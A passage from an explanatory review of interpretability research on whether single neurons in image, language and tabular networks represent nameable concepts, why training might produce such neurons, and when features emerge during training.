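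| Added text | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text. Knowing what a neuron responds to helped them predict a mistake, which is some evidence for (b), though indirect, because adding a word changes many neurons at once. They came closer to a proper test when they artificially raised an emotion neuron's activation while CLIP processed a blank image, which also raised the score of the matching emotion word.

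However, neurons may not be the best place to intervene. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect of written labels to certain attention heads, the components of a transformer's attention blocks. Switching these heads off improved CLIP's performance on mislabelled images by up to 22% and reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

### Sentiment, French and computer code

The best-known neuron in a language model tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units took clearly different values for positive and negative reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). Applying a cut-off to this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units increased the accuracy only to 92.9%.

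The unit also controls the sentiment of the text the network writes, which becomes positive when the unit is fixed at +1 and negative when it is fixed at −1 (*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, 2019). This is better evidence for (b) than exists for most famous neurons. But sentiment is unusually useful for predicting reviews, so the case may not be typical.

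Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched more broadly, looking for more than 100 concepts in seven open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a concept is present from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe picks out the single neuron that best predicts the concept.

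Some neurons in the middle layers of language models fire almost exclusively on French, on US patents, or on code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code. Ablating these neurons mainly harmed predictions of the matching kind of text, though much less in the largest model tested than in the smallest.

Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic but say that it is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and a random sample could easily miss a rare second trigger. Another of their neurons shows how a good score can mislead. It detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines precision (the share of the neuron's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects):

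F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were section headings. Suppose a neuron fires on 950 of 1,000 title tokens and on 1 in 1,000 other tokens. In a test with 1,000 tokens of each kind, it makes one false detection and scores 0.97. In a collection with 1,000 title tokens and 2 million others, it fires on 2,000 of the others, and titles make up about a third of its activations.

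In the early layers, the probes found many neurons that seemed to detect compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, so the model represents the phrase well by using several neurons together.

Larger models had clearer single neurons for some concepts, such as programming languages and facts about people, but not for others, such as parts of speech. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models can also split a concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

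### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron's meaning comes from the data and the task rather than its random starting weights, a similar neuron should appear when the network is retrained from different ones. Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in every image network they explored in detail. Neurons are less consistent across versions of CLIP. Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every version. Every version has an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron and seem to include the UK in a Europe neuron.

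Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured recurrence across five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the others. Some correlation will occur by chance among so many candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models:

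excess correlation = average best match among real neurons − average best match among mixed neurons

For example, if the best matches average 0.85 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixed ones, the excess is 0.60. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) exceeded this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small.

These are small shares, though they depend on a threshold that the researchers admit has no principled basis. A neuron can also fail the test and still have a meaning, because two training runs may divide the same subject between neurons in different ways, as CLIP does with the UK and Europe. The universal neurons do look more like concept detectors than the rest. They are usually silent and occasionally very active, whereas the inputs to other neurons' activation function typically follow a bell curve. Most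 of those the researchers could interpret belong to a few families:

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it (18 of 26 letters) | A type of unigram neuron |
| Previous token | Something about the token before, such as a comma | Layers 4–6 |
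| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Plurals, negation, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or place, such as medicine, Canada or Japan | Not measured |

In later layers, almost all the universal neurons are easier to describe by their outputs. Some raise the probability of a set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower it. Oddly, a neuron that lowers the probability of years fires more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and keep the prediction from becoming overconfident.

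### A test on tables

TabPFN predicts a missing column in a table from the other columns. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Ricardo Knauer and Erik Rodner searched the network's 2,304 neurons for ones selective for patients' diagnostic codes as it processed emergency department records. Their test includes an estimate of how selective a neuron might appear by chance, which studies of famous neurons often omit.

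For each concept, they ranked the N neurons by how much information each neuron's activation gives about whether the concept is present. A neuron of rank r has a surprisal of −log(r/N), so the top neuron has a surprisal of log 2,304 = 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all C concepts.

If neurons and concepts are unrelated, r/N is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives the surprisal an exponential distribution. Dividing one such number by the sum of C of them gives a Beta(1, C − 1) distribution. The probability that a neuron's selectivity for a given concept reaches s by chance is therefore

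p = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

With 20 concepts and a selectivity of 0.5, p is about 0.000002. But the search runs two tests on each of 2,304 × 20 pairs, and multiplying p by the number of tests gives 0.18, which isn't significant. A selectivity of 0.6 would give a corrected value of about 0.003, which is significant. The surprisal adds little to this test, since every concept has a top-ranked neuron even if none tracks it well.

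Knauer and Rodner applied the test to the best neuron for each of four prediction tasks, and two of the four neurons passed. One responded to congenital malformations with a selectivity of 0.73, the highest they found, and the other responded to transport accidents with a selectivity of 0.62. They concluded that they had found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells.

The formula assumes that the scores for different concepts are independent, but diagnoses are not. In Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), *ConceptTracer*, the group replaced it with a test that shuffles the diagnoses between patients while keeping each patient's diagnoses together. The general result held up better than the findings about particular neurons. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly selective, but the leading concepts now included depressive episodes and heart failure, and transport accidents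 had dropped out. The group had also changed the measure of selectivity, the version of TabPFN and the rule for excluding rare diagnoses, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

### Which claims the cases support

| Neurons | (a) Responds selectively to the concept | (b) The network uses it as the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and cats (Le and colleagues) | Moderate evidence | Not tested |
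| Objects in scenes | Good evidence at high activations | Not tested on the neurons |
| Curves | Very strong evidence | Not tested in these studies |
| People and ideas in CLIP | Strong evidence at high activations | Some evidence, mainly for emotions |
| Sentiment | Strong evidence in reviews | Strong evidence from generated text |
| French and Go code | Strong evidence | Some evidence from ablation |
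| Diagnoses in TabPFN | Weak to moderate evidence | Not tested |

The recurring GPT-2 neurons are too varied for one row. Many support (a), and the researchers also tested the effects of a few. For instance, fixing one neuron in the last layer at a high value made the model's predictions less certain without much changing their order.

None of these cases shows (c), that most neurons have an accurate description. The most favourable evidence comes from CLIP, where Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. They relied largely on what activated each neuron most, and the sample came from one layer. The figures for GPT-2 (1–4%) and TabPFN (under 1%) are much lower partly because they count only neurons that pass a strict statistical test, which a neuron with a good description might fail.

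Famous examples make neurons look clearer than they usually are, because each was selected by a search. Le and colleagues reported the best face neuron in the network, and a sparse probe finds the best neuron for a concept chosen in advance. Neurons that respond to something with no name rarely become famous examples, and neither do concepts that have no matching neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one such concept, San Francisco. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken there, and can sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron or a neat combination of neurons for ideas such as "California" and "city".

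## Why would training give single neurons a meaning?

Training lowers the loss, and no term in the loss rewards neurons for having a meaning that people can name. The first question is therefore why a neuron moves towards a useful property of the data at all, since a network in the lazy regime can fit its data without this. The second is why one neuron should represent a property when a mixture of many could represent it equally well. Theorists have a fairly good answer to the first question but only partial answers to the second.

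### How a neuron turns towards a useful property

Suppose each input x is a list of 1,000 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the right answer is the first number, y = x₁. The network has one neuron with a random weight vector w of length 1. The network's output is c·ReLU(w·x), where c is a small positive output weight. The cosine of the angle between w and the x₁ direction is 1 if the neuron responds only to x₁ and 0 if it ignores x₁. For a random w, the cosine's typical size is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

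If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over inputs, then gradient descent moves w in the direction

−∂L/∂w = (c/2)e₁ − (c²/2)w

where e₁ is an arrow of length 1 along x₁. The neuron is active on half of all inputs, and on those inputs the other 999 numbers are still uncorrelated with the answer, so their contributions cancel. The second term only shortens w slightly, and it is negligible when c is small. The first step therefore points along x₁, although the neuron began with almost no preference for it.

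A step of length s changes a cosine of 0.03 to (0.03 + s)/√(1 + 0.06s + s²). If s = 1, the cosine rises to about 0.72, and x₁ accounts for about half the variance of w·x, up from 0.1%. If s = 0.01, the cosine rises only to 0.04, and the neuron still responds to a nearly random mixture.

### When neurons barely move

How far a neuron travels depends mainly on how far it must go before the network's answers are right. Replace the single neuron with n neurons:

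f(x) = (α/n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

Half the output weights aᵢ are fixed at +1 and half at −1, and α scales the whole output. If n is very large, the output starts close to zero. Once every neuron has moved a distance s along x₁ (forwards if aᵢ is +1, backwards if it is −1), the output is αs·x₁/2, so the network fits the target when s = 2/α. With α = 2, each neuron has to move a distance of 1, which makes it much more selective for x₁. With α = 200, a distance of 0.01 is enough, because tiny changes in thousands of neurons add up. The error then disappears before any neuron has changed much. Bigger steps wouldn't help, since a step of length 1 would make the output 100 times too large.

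The network with α = 200 is in the lazy regime. Its weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a straight-line approximation describes it throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

In the lazy regime, training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. The features for an input x are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), which measure how fast the output would change with each weight at the random starting weights θ₀. The result depends on the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on one input also changes the output for another. The hidden activations for a given input hardly change during this kind of training. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but all of them require at least that these activations change, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and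 colleagues, 2026) points out.

Three settings help determine which regime a network is in:

- Width. The usual convention divides the output by √n, not n, which amounts to setting α = √n. Neurons then have to move about 0.2 in a network with 100 neurons but only 0.01 in one with 40,000, so wider networks are lazier. Dividing by n instead keeps α fixed and allows feature learning at any width.
- Initialisation scale. What matters is how far a neuron moves relative to its starting length. If w starts with length 0.01, a step of 0.01 is enough to raise the cosine to 0.72.
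- Learning rate. This determines how quickly the neurons move, and many small steps can take them as far as one large one. But when the output is divided by n, each neuron's gradient shrinks in proportion to n as well. The learning rate has to grow with the width, or training may end before the neurons have gone anywhere.

Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows both regimes in one small network. They trained 200 ReLU neurons to imitate a network of three neurons. With α = 0.1, the weight vectors grew and gathered around the directions of those three neurons. With α = 30, they hardly moved, though the loss still fell. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to lazy. If so, fine-tuning may leave most neurons responding to much the same things as before.

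Harder targets give a neuron a weaker initial pull. If the target is x₁² − 1 instead of x₁, the pull towards x₁ falls from 0.5c to about 0.025c, because it is now proportional to the neuron's initial cosine with x₁. The neuron turns slowly at first, then speeds up. Simon and colleagues summarise proofs that when a target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, networks that learn features need fewer examples than lazy ones, and their first-layer weights grow mainly within the space those directions span. These proofs assume normally distributed inputs and targets of a particular form, and no general theory yet covers realistic data.

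They also leave the second question open. Suppose a network must produce x₁ and x₂ as separate outputs. The input weights of a neuron with output weights c₁ and c₂ first move along c₁e₁ + c₂e₂, which is a mixture of the two properties if the output weights are random. Gradient descent has then found the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂ without giving each property its own neuron.

### What makes a neuron's axis special

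In a layer without a nonlinearity, there is no reason for a single neuron to represent a property. Suppose the layer computes h = Wx and the next layer computes Vh. For any rotation matrix Q, we can replace W with QW and V with VQᵀ without changing the output, because VQᵀQWx = VWx. The usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights doesn't change either. If the original layer had one neuron for wheels and one for fur, a 45° rotation replaces them with one for (wheels + fur)/√2 and one for (fur − wheels)/√2, so neither neuron represents wheels alone.

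A ReLU breaks this equivalence. If h = (1, −1), the ReLU outputs (1, 0). Rotating h 45° clockwise first gives (0, −1.41), and the ReLU then outputs (0, 0). Rotating back can't recover the 1. The ReLU therefore gives the layer a privileged basis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

Network Dissection's rotation test showed that neurons' axes are special in trained image networks, but not why. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, varied the suspected cause, which is the set of axes along which the nonlinearity is applied. He trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and applied the nonlinearity along axes other than the neurons' own. He then swept a narrow cone from one axis to another and counted the activation vectors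 inside it.

After training, the vectors clustered around the new axes, with no sign of this around the ordinary ones. The layer had no activation function before it, so the learned weights must have caused the clustering. This is good causal evidence, at least in small networks, that the nonlinearity determines which axes are special, but it doesn't show that each special axis has one meaning.

### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

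The most developed theory of why each neuron should represent one property comes from neuroscience. A brain cell can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that these two constraints can favour representing each property in a separate neuron. The rough equivalents in artificial networks are ReLUs, which keep activations from going negative, and penalties, which can keep activations and weights small.

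Suppose two independent properties, e₁ and e₂, each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents e₁ needs a baseline of 1 so that its activation never falls below zero. A neuron that represents (e₁ + e₂)/√2 needs a baseline of √2, because both properties may reach −1 at once. The energy is the average squared activation, which equals the variance plus the baseline squared. If one neuron represents e₁ and another represents e₂, their total energy is 2/3 + 1 + 1 = 2.67. Two neurons that represent (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 carry the same information, but their total energy is 2/3 + 2 + 2 = 4.67.

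For any number of independent properties, each with variance σ² and a range from −a to a, the minimum energy is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σ_{k≠l} |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

Mⱼₖ is the weight of property k in neuron j, and C is the neurons' total variance. The theorem holds C fixed so that silencing the neurons can't reduce the energy. The double sum is zero only if no neuron mixes two properties.

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of six independent properties. Shallow linear networks separated the properties only when non-negativity, the activation penalty and the weight penalty were all present. In deeper ReLU networks trained on nonlinear data, only the later layers separated them.

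The theorems cover only activations that are linear functions of the properties. Whittington and colleagues originally stated one of them more broadly, and their correction gives a counterexample to the broader version. Four neurons output ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), where u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Every neuron mixes both properties, yet the total energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear representation with readout weights of the same size. Replacing u and v with e₁ and e₂ separates the properties but leaves the energy at 2/3, so in this example penalizing energy does not favor separate neurons over mixed ones. The claim that penalizing energy separates properties in nonlinear networks therefore depends on the experiments.

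Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for the linear case. It depends mainly on which combinations of extreme values occur, because these determine the baselines. The properties don't have to be statistically independent. The table compares two neurons that represent s₁ and s₂ with two that represent (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, for data spread evenly over three shapes.

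| Where the pairs (s₁, s₂) fall | Baselines squared, separate neurons | Baselines squared, mixed neurons | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with corners at (±1, ±1) | 2 | 4 | Separate |
| Disc of radius 1 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 2 | 1 | Mixed |

Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing one point changed the best representation from one that encodes properties in separate neurons to one that mixes them. They found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network was given a picture with one bright pixel and had to output which region the pixel was in and where it lay within that region. The neurons separated the two properties when all combinations occurred, and increasingly mixed them as the researchers removed the corners of the data. Removing the diagonal did not cause mixing, and correlations that left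 the corners in place caused less of it. Without the non-negativity and energy constraints, the neurons mixed the properties even when the two were independent.

### Sparse weights

Capping the number of non-zero weights also makes some axes better than others. If each neuron has only one or two connections, almost any rotation replaces zeros with small non-zero weights and exceeds the cap. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code under such a cap. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited non-zero activations to roughly one in four.

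Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of connected units that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its neurons is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. When they checked the nodes on the full range of training text, some responded to exactly one thing but others did not.

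For a model of fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights (Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights) while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

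Sparsity may help only under certain conditions. Whittington and colleagues tried penalties that encourage sparse activations and sparse weights in small linear networks, and neither separated the properties. Gao's transformers are nonlinear and combine both kinds of sparsity, among other differences, so the results don't contradict each other.

### The optimiser

The axes of a transformer's residual stream are not quite arbitrary in practice, although the rotation argument implies they should be. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) rules out two obvious causes, layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector) and rounding errors, and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

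Plain gradient descent moves straight down the gradient, whichever axes are used to describe it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient on two weights is (1, 0.1), Adam's first step changes both by nearly the same amount, so it moves at an angle to the gradient. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient lies along the first axis, Adam moves straight along it. According to *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, rotating a network's weights before training and undoing the rotation afterwards gives the same model as before with gradient descent, but a different one with Adam. Zhang, Maes and colleagues found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2025) that Adam also works less well on transformers after a random rotation.

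Some other optimisers don't depend on the axes in this way. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a simple model, the product of two matrices, which allows the same kind of rotation as a linear layer. Gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo preserve this symmetry, while Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp break it. If Adam is the main cause of special axes in the residual stream, the axes should be less special in models trained with Muon.

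The effect is small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models. To compare two models, they matched each axis of one with the most closely correlated axis of the other, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the original axes did better in every comparison. The original axes also matched linguistic properties and human brain activity slightly better than randomly rotated axes did, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than either.

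Models at random initialisation showed almost no such advantage, so training must produce most of it. As a possible cause besides the Adam optimiser, de Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual axis may get its selectivity from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it. They add that an axis can be special without being monosemantic, since it only has to carry more information about something than a random direction does.

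### Replacing backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, passes the error at the output back through every layer. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a learning rule closer to those in brains would produce neurons with clearer meanings. Their algorithm trains each layer separately. It adds two examples together and adjusts the layer to respond strongly to the sum if they belong to the same broad class and weakly if they don't. Each class also has its own group of neurons, which processes only examples assigned to that class.

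Tang and colleagues trained a three-layer module of this kind on CLIP's representations of images. For each of 430 neurons, a language model wrote a one-sentence explanation from the 20 images that activated the neuron most. Two language models then judged whether the explanation fitted each image, and found that it did about 83% of the time. Neurons in the first layer responded to specific objects such as eggnog, while some in the third responded to backgrounds such as water.

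This is weak evidence that the learning rule itself gives neurons meanings. The researchers had selected those 430 neurons because their top images resembled each other, and the test used only those images. The class labels and separate groups also built in some specialisation, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained in the ordinary way, had already learned many of the features. Tang and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, but they reported the accuracy of these networks and not how clear their neurons were. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 87.9% for backpropagation.

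### Maximum margins and properties without names

In some tasks, theorists can prove exactly what each neuron will represent. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies modular addition, which is like addition on a clock with p hours. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. Its margin is the smallest difference, over all examples, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. If training includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the best solution is close to the one with the largest margin for weights of a given size.

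Morwani and colleagues proved that in any maximum-margin solution, each neuron's weights form waves of a single frequency k, such as cos(2πka/p). Their neurons square their input, so a neuron computes (uₐ + v_b)², which contains the product 2uₐv_b. If both are waves of frequency k, the identity

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

turns the product into a wave that depends on a + b, plus one that depends on a − b. The output weights can then give each answer a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer. Combining neurons with different frequencies reinforces the right answer and cancels the rest.

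Other weights that mix many frequencies in each neuron also fit every example, but with smaller margins. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, training on every possible sum, and an unusual measure of weight size. However, Morwani and colleagues found similar waves in a ReLU network trained with an ordinary weight penalty. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reaches a similar result by analysing the course of training instead of its end point. In its simplified model, the network learns one frequency after another, and for almost all starting weights each neuron specialises in a single frequency.

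These neurons have precise meanings and are essential to the answer, but no everyday concept describes them. Someone looking at the sums that most activate one of them would probably see no pattern unless they knew to look for waves. The theory predicts that neurons will represent properties that suit the task, the data and the constraints on the network, and people may not have names for those properties.

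The energy argument has the same limitation. The diamond in the table is a smaller square turned by 45°, so the neurons that use the least energy represent s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂, even if s₁ and s₂ are the properties that people name. The theorems also start from a list of properties that the theorist chose. Photographs come with no such list, and their pixels depend nonlinearly on objects, positions and lighting. As Whittington and colleagues note, other researchers have proved that no method can recover the original properties from nonlinear mixtures without further assumptions about the data or the model.

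## When during training do the meanings appear?

The theories of energy and margins describe where training should end. A network takes thousands or millions of steps to get there, and its features don't all appear at once. In one simple kind of network, theorists can calculate exactly the order in which they appear.

### Broad distinctions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer. It receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output the item's properties, such as "can fly". Its output is W₂W₁x, so it can compute only what a network with a single weight matrix can, but it learns differently.

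Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item also has a property of its own. The correlations between items and properties break down into independent patterns called modes. One mode separates animals from plants, and another separates the canary from the salmon. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger for the animal–plant mode because that distinction explains more of the data.

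If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network's version of a mode grows from its starting strength a₀ according to

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, this takes ln(2,999)/6 ≈ 1.3 time constants for a mode of strength 3 and ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.5 for a mode of strength 1. The table shows how much of each mode the network has learned over time, and compares this with a network that has no hidden layer.

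| Time constants | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Either mode, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

With a hidden layer, each mode stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly. Smaller starting weights make the rise look more abrupt. If a₀ is 0.000001 instead of 0.001, the strong mode takes nearly twice as long to reach half strength, but its rise from 10% to 90% still takes about 0.73 time constants. Without a hidden layer, both modes grow together and there are no steps.

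Between steps, the network can make mistakes that nothing in its data supports. Once it can tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, its estimate of the chance that a salmon can fly rises. The estimate falls again only when the network learns the next mode, which separates birds from fish.

Real networks are nonlinear, but Simon and colleagues report that they too often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. In linear networks, smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier training steps all strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. (Which of two cues a network learns first also matters for shortcuts.)

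### From the layer to the neuron

The formula describes the hidden layer as a whole. Neuron j's activation for item i is

hⱼ(i) = Σₖ Rⱼₖ √aₖ(t) vₖ(i)

where vₖ(i) is the item's position on mode k and R is a rotation that the theory leaves arbitrary. Most rotations give every neuron a share of every mode. The theory therefore predicts when the layer will separate animals from plants, but not whether any single neuron will.

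In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied a ReLU network trained on data from K clusters, which may overlap. Each cluster c has its own centre μ_c, and the right answer for an input in that cluster depends on its position along a direction v_c that matters only there. The network receives no cluster labels. They proved that if the hidden weights start small enough and the output weights start at zero, then early in training each neuron's weights come to lie almost entirely in the plane spanned by μ_c and v_c for a single cluster c.

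At this stage the network's output is still close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron turns in the direction that increases the correlation between its activation and the right answer, or decreases it if the neuron's output weight is negative. A randomly initialised neuron almost never settles on a mixture of clusters, because every such mixture is unstable. Its starting direction determines which cluster it joins, and each cluster is equally likely. To have at least a 99% chance of covering 25 clusters, the network needs 25·ln(25/0.01), or about 196 neurons.

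In this setting, neurons specialise before the loss has fallen much, so someone watching only the network's accuracy would miss it. The proof covers only idealised data and one kind of answer. Specialised weights also don't guarantee a monosemantic neuron, because v_c can activate the neuron on inputs from other clusters.

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained ReLU networks on data with 25 well-separated clusters. About 16% of the active neurons had specialised weights, compared with none when the researchers randomised the weights' directions. Of the specialised neurons, 66% got more than half of their total squared activation from their own cluster. In networks with gated ReGLU neurons, the two percentages were 44% and 96%.

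### Selectivity over checkpoints

Researchers can follow a real network through training by saving copies of it, called checkpoints. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, did this with language models designed to make single units easier to track. In all but the last two layers, these models keep only the 64 largest of the residual stream's 1,024 or 2,048 entries and set the rest to zero. Like a ReLU, this gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Takahashi and colleagues call the entries neurons.

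They measured selectivity with token entropy. For each neuron, they averaged the activation on each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, scaled these averages to add up to 1, and calculated

H = −Σ p_d ln p_d

A neuron that responds equally to every token scores 10.4, and one that responds equally to 1,000 tokens and no others scores 6.9. In an ordinary 24-layer model, the average score was 9.3–9.5 in the first few layers, dropped sharply around layers 5 to 7, and rose again to 8–9 near the output. In the TopK models, it was 6–7 in every layer except the last two.

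Over training, the lower end of the range fell gradually in the TopK layers, so the most selective neurons became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues also traced entry 894, which responds to the word "work". It responded selectively only in the lower layers for about the first 1,000 steps, and later in nearly all layers.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it seems. The researchers introduced the 64-entry limit gradually over the first 4,000 steps (20% of training), so some of the early increase in selectivity may come from the limit itself. Entry 894 is also a single example, which they found in the trained model and then traced back through training. The TopK models are also less capable than ordinary ones. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the larger, 24-layer TopK model scored 33%, compared with 64% for its ordinary counterpart.

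### Features across pretraining

Most research on ordinary language models has to deal with features that don't line up with single neurons. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, they get a different dictionary each time and can't easily match the items. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once:

activations at checkpoint θ ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·d_{i,θ} + b_θ

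Feature i has one activation fᵢ(x) for each input x, but a separate output vector d_{i,θ} for each checkpoint θ. The sparsity penalty shrinks this vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help, so the vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, using 32 checkpoints between steps 0 and 143,000. Some features, mostly for specific tokens, were already present in the randomly initialized network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000. Each feature's direction after that point was nearly at right angles to its direction before, and from then on it turned only slowly.

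The loss had already fallen a long way by step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that in this early period the model mostly learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

Within the second phase, some features appeared abruptly and others grew gradually. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000–5,000. Those that detect a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

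Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 10,000 steps, and the last eight are spaced nearly 14,000 steps apart, so a late feature that seems to appear abruptly may have taken thousands of steps to form. Ge and colleagues also report that most features last for over 60% of the checkpoints, but because the spacing is uneven, this doesn't mean they last for 60% of training.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) asked when features start to matter for choosing the right verb form, as in "the teachers are". Pythia-1B's accuracy at this task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The model saw about 2 million tokens per step, so this range includes Ge's turning point at step 1,000, which is less than 1% of the way through training.

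For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing it would affect the choice of verb at three checkpoints, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. These are some of the results for Pythia-1B:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
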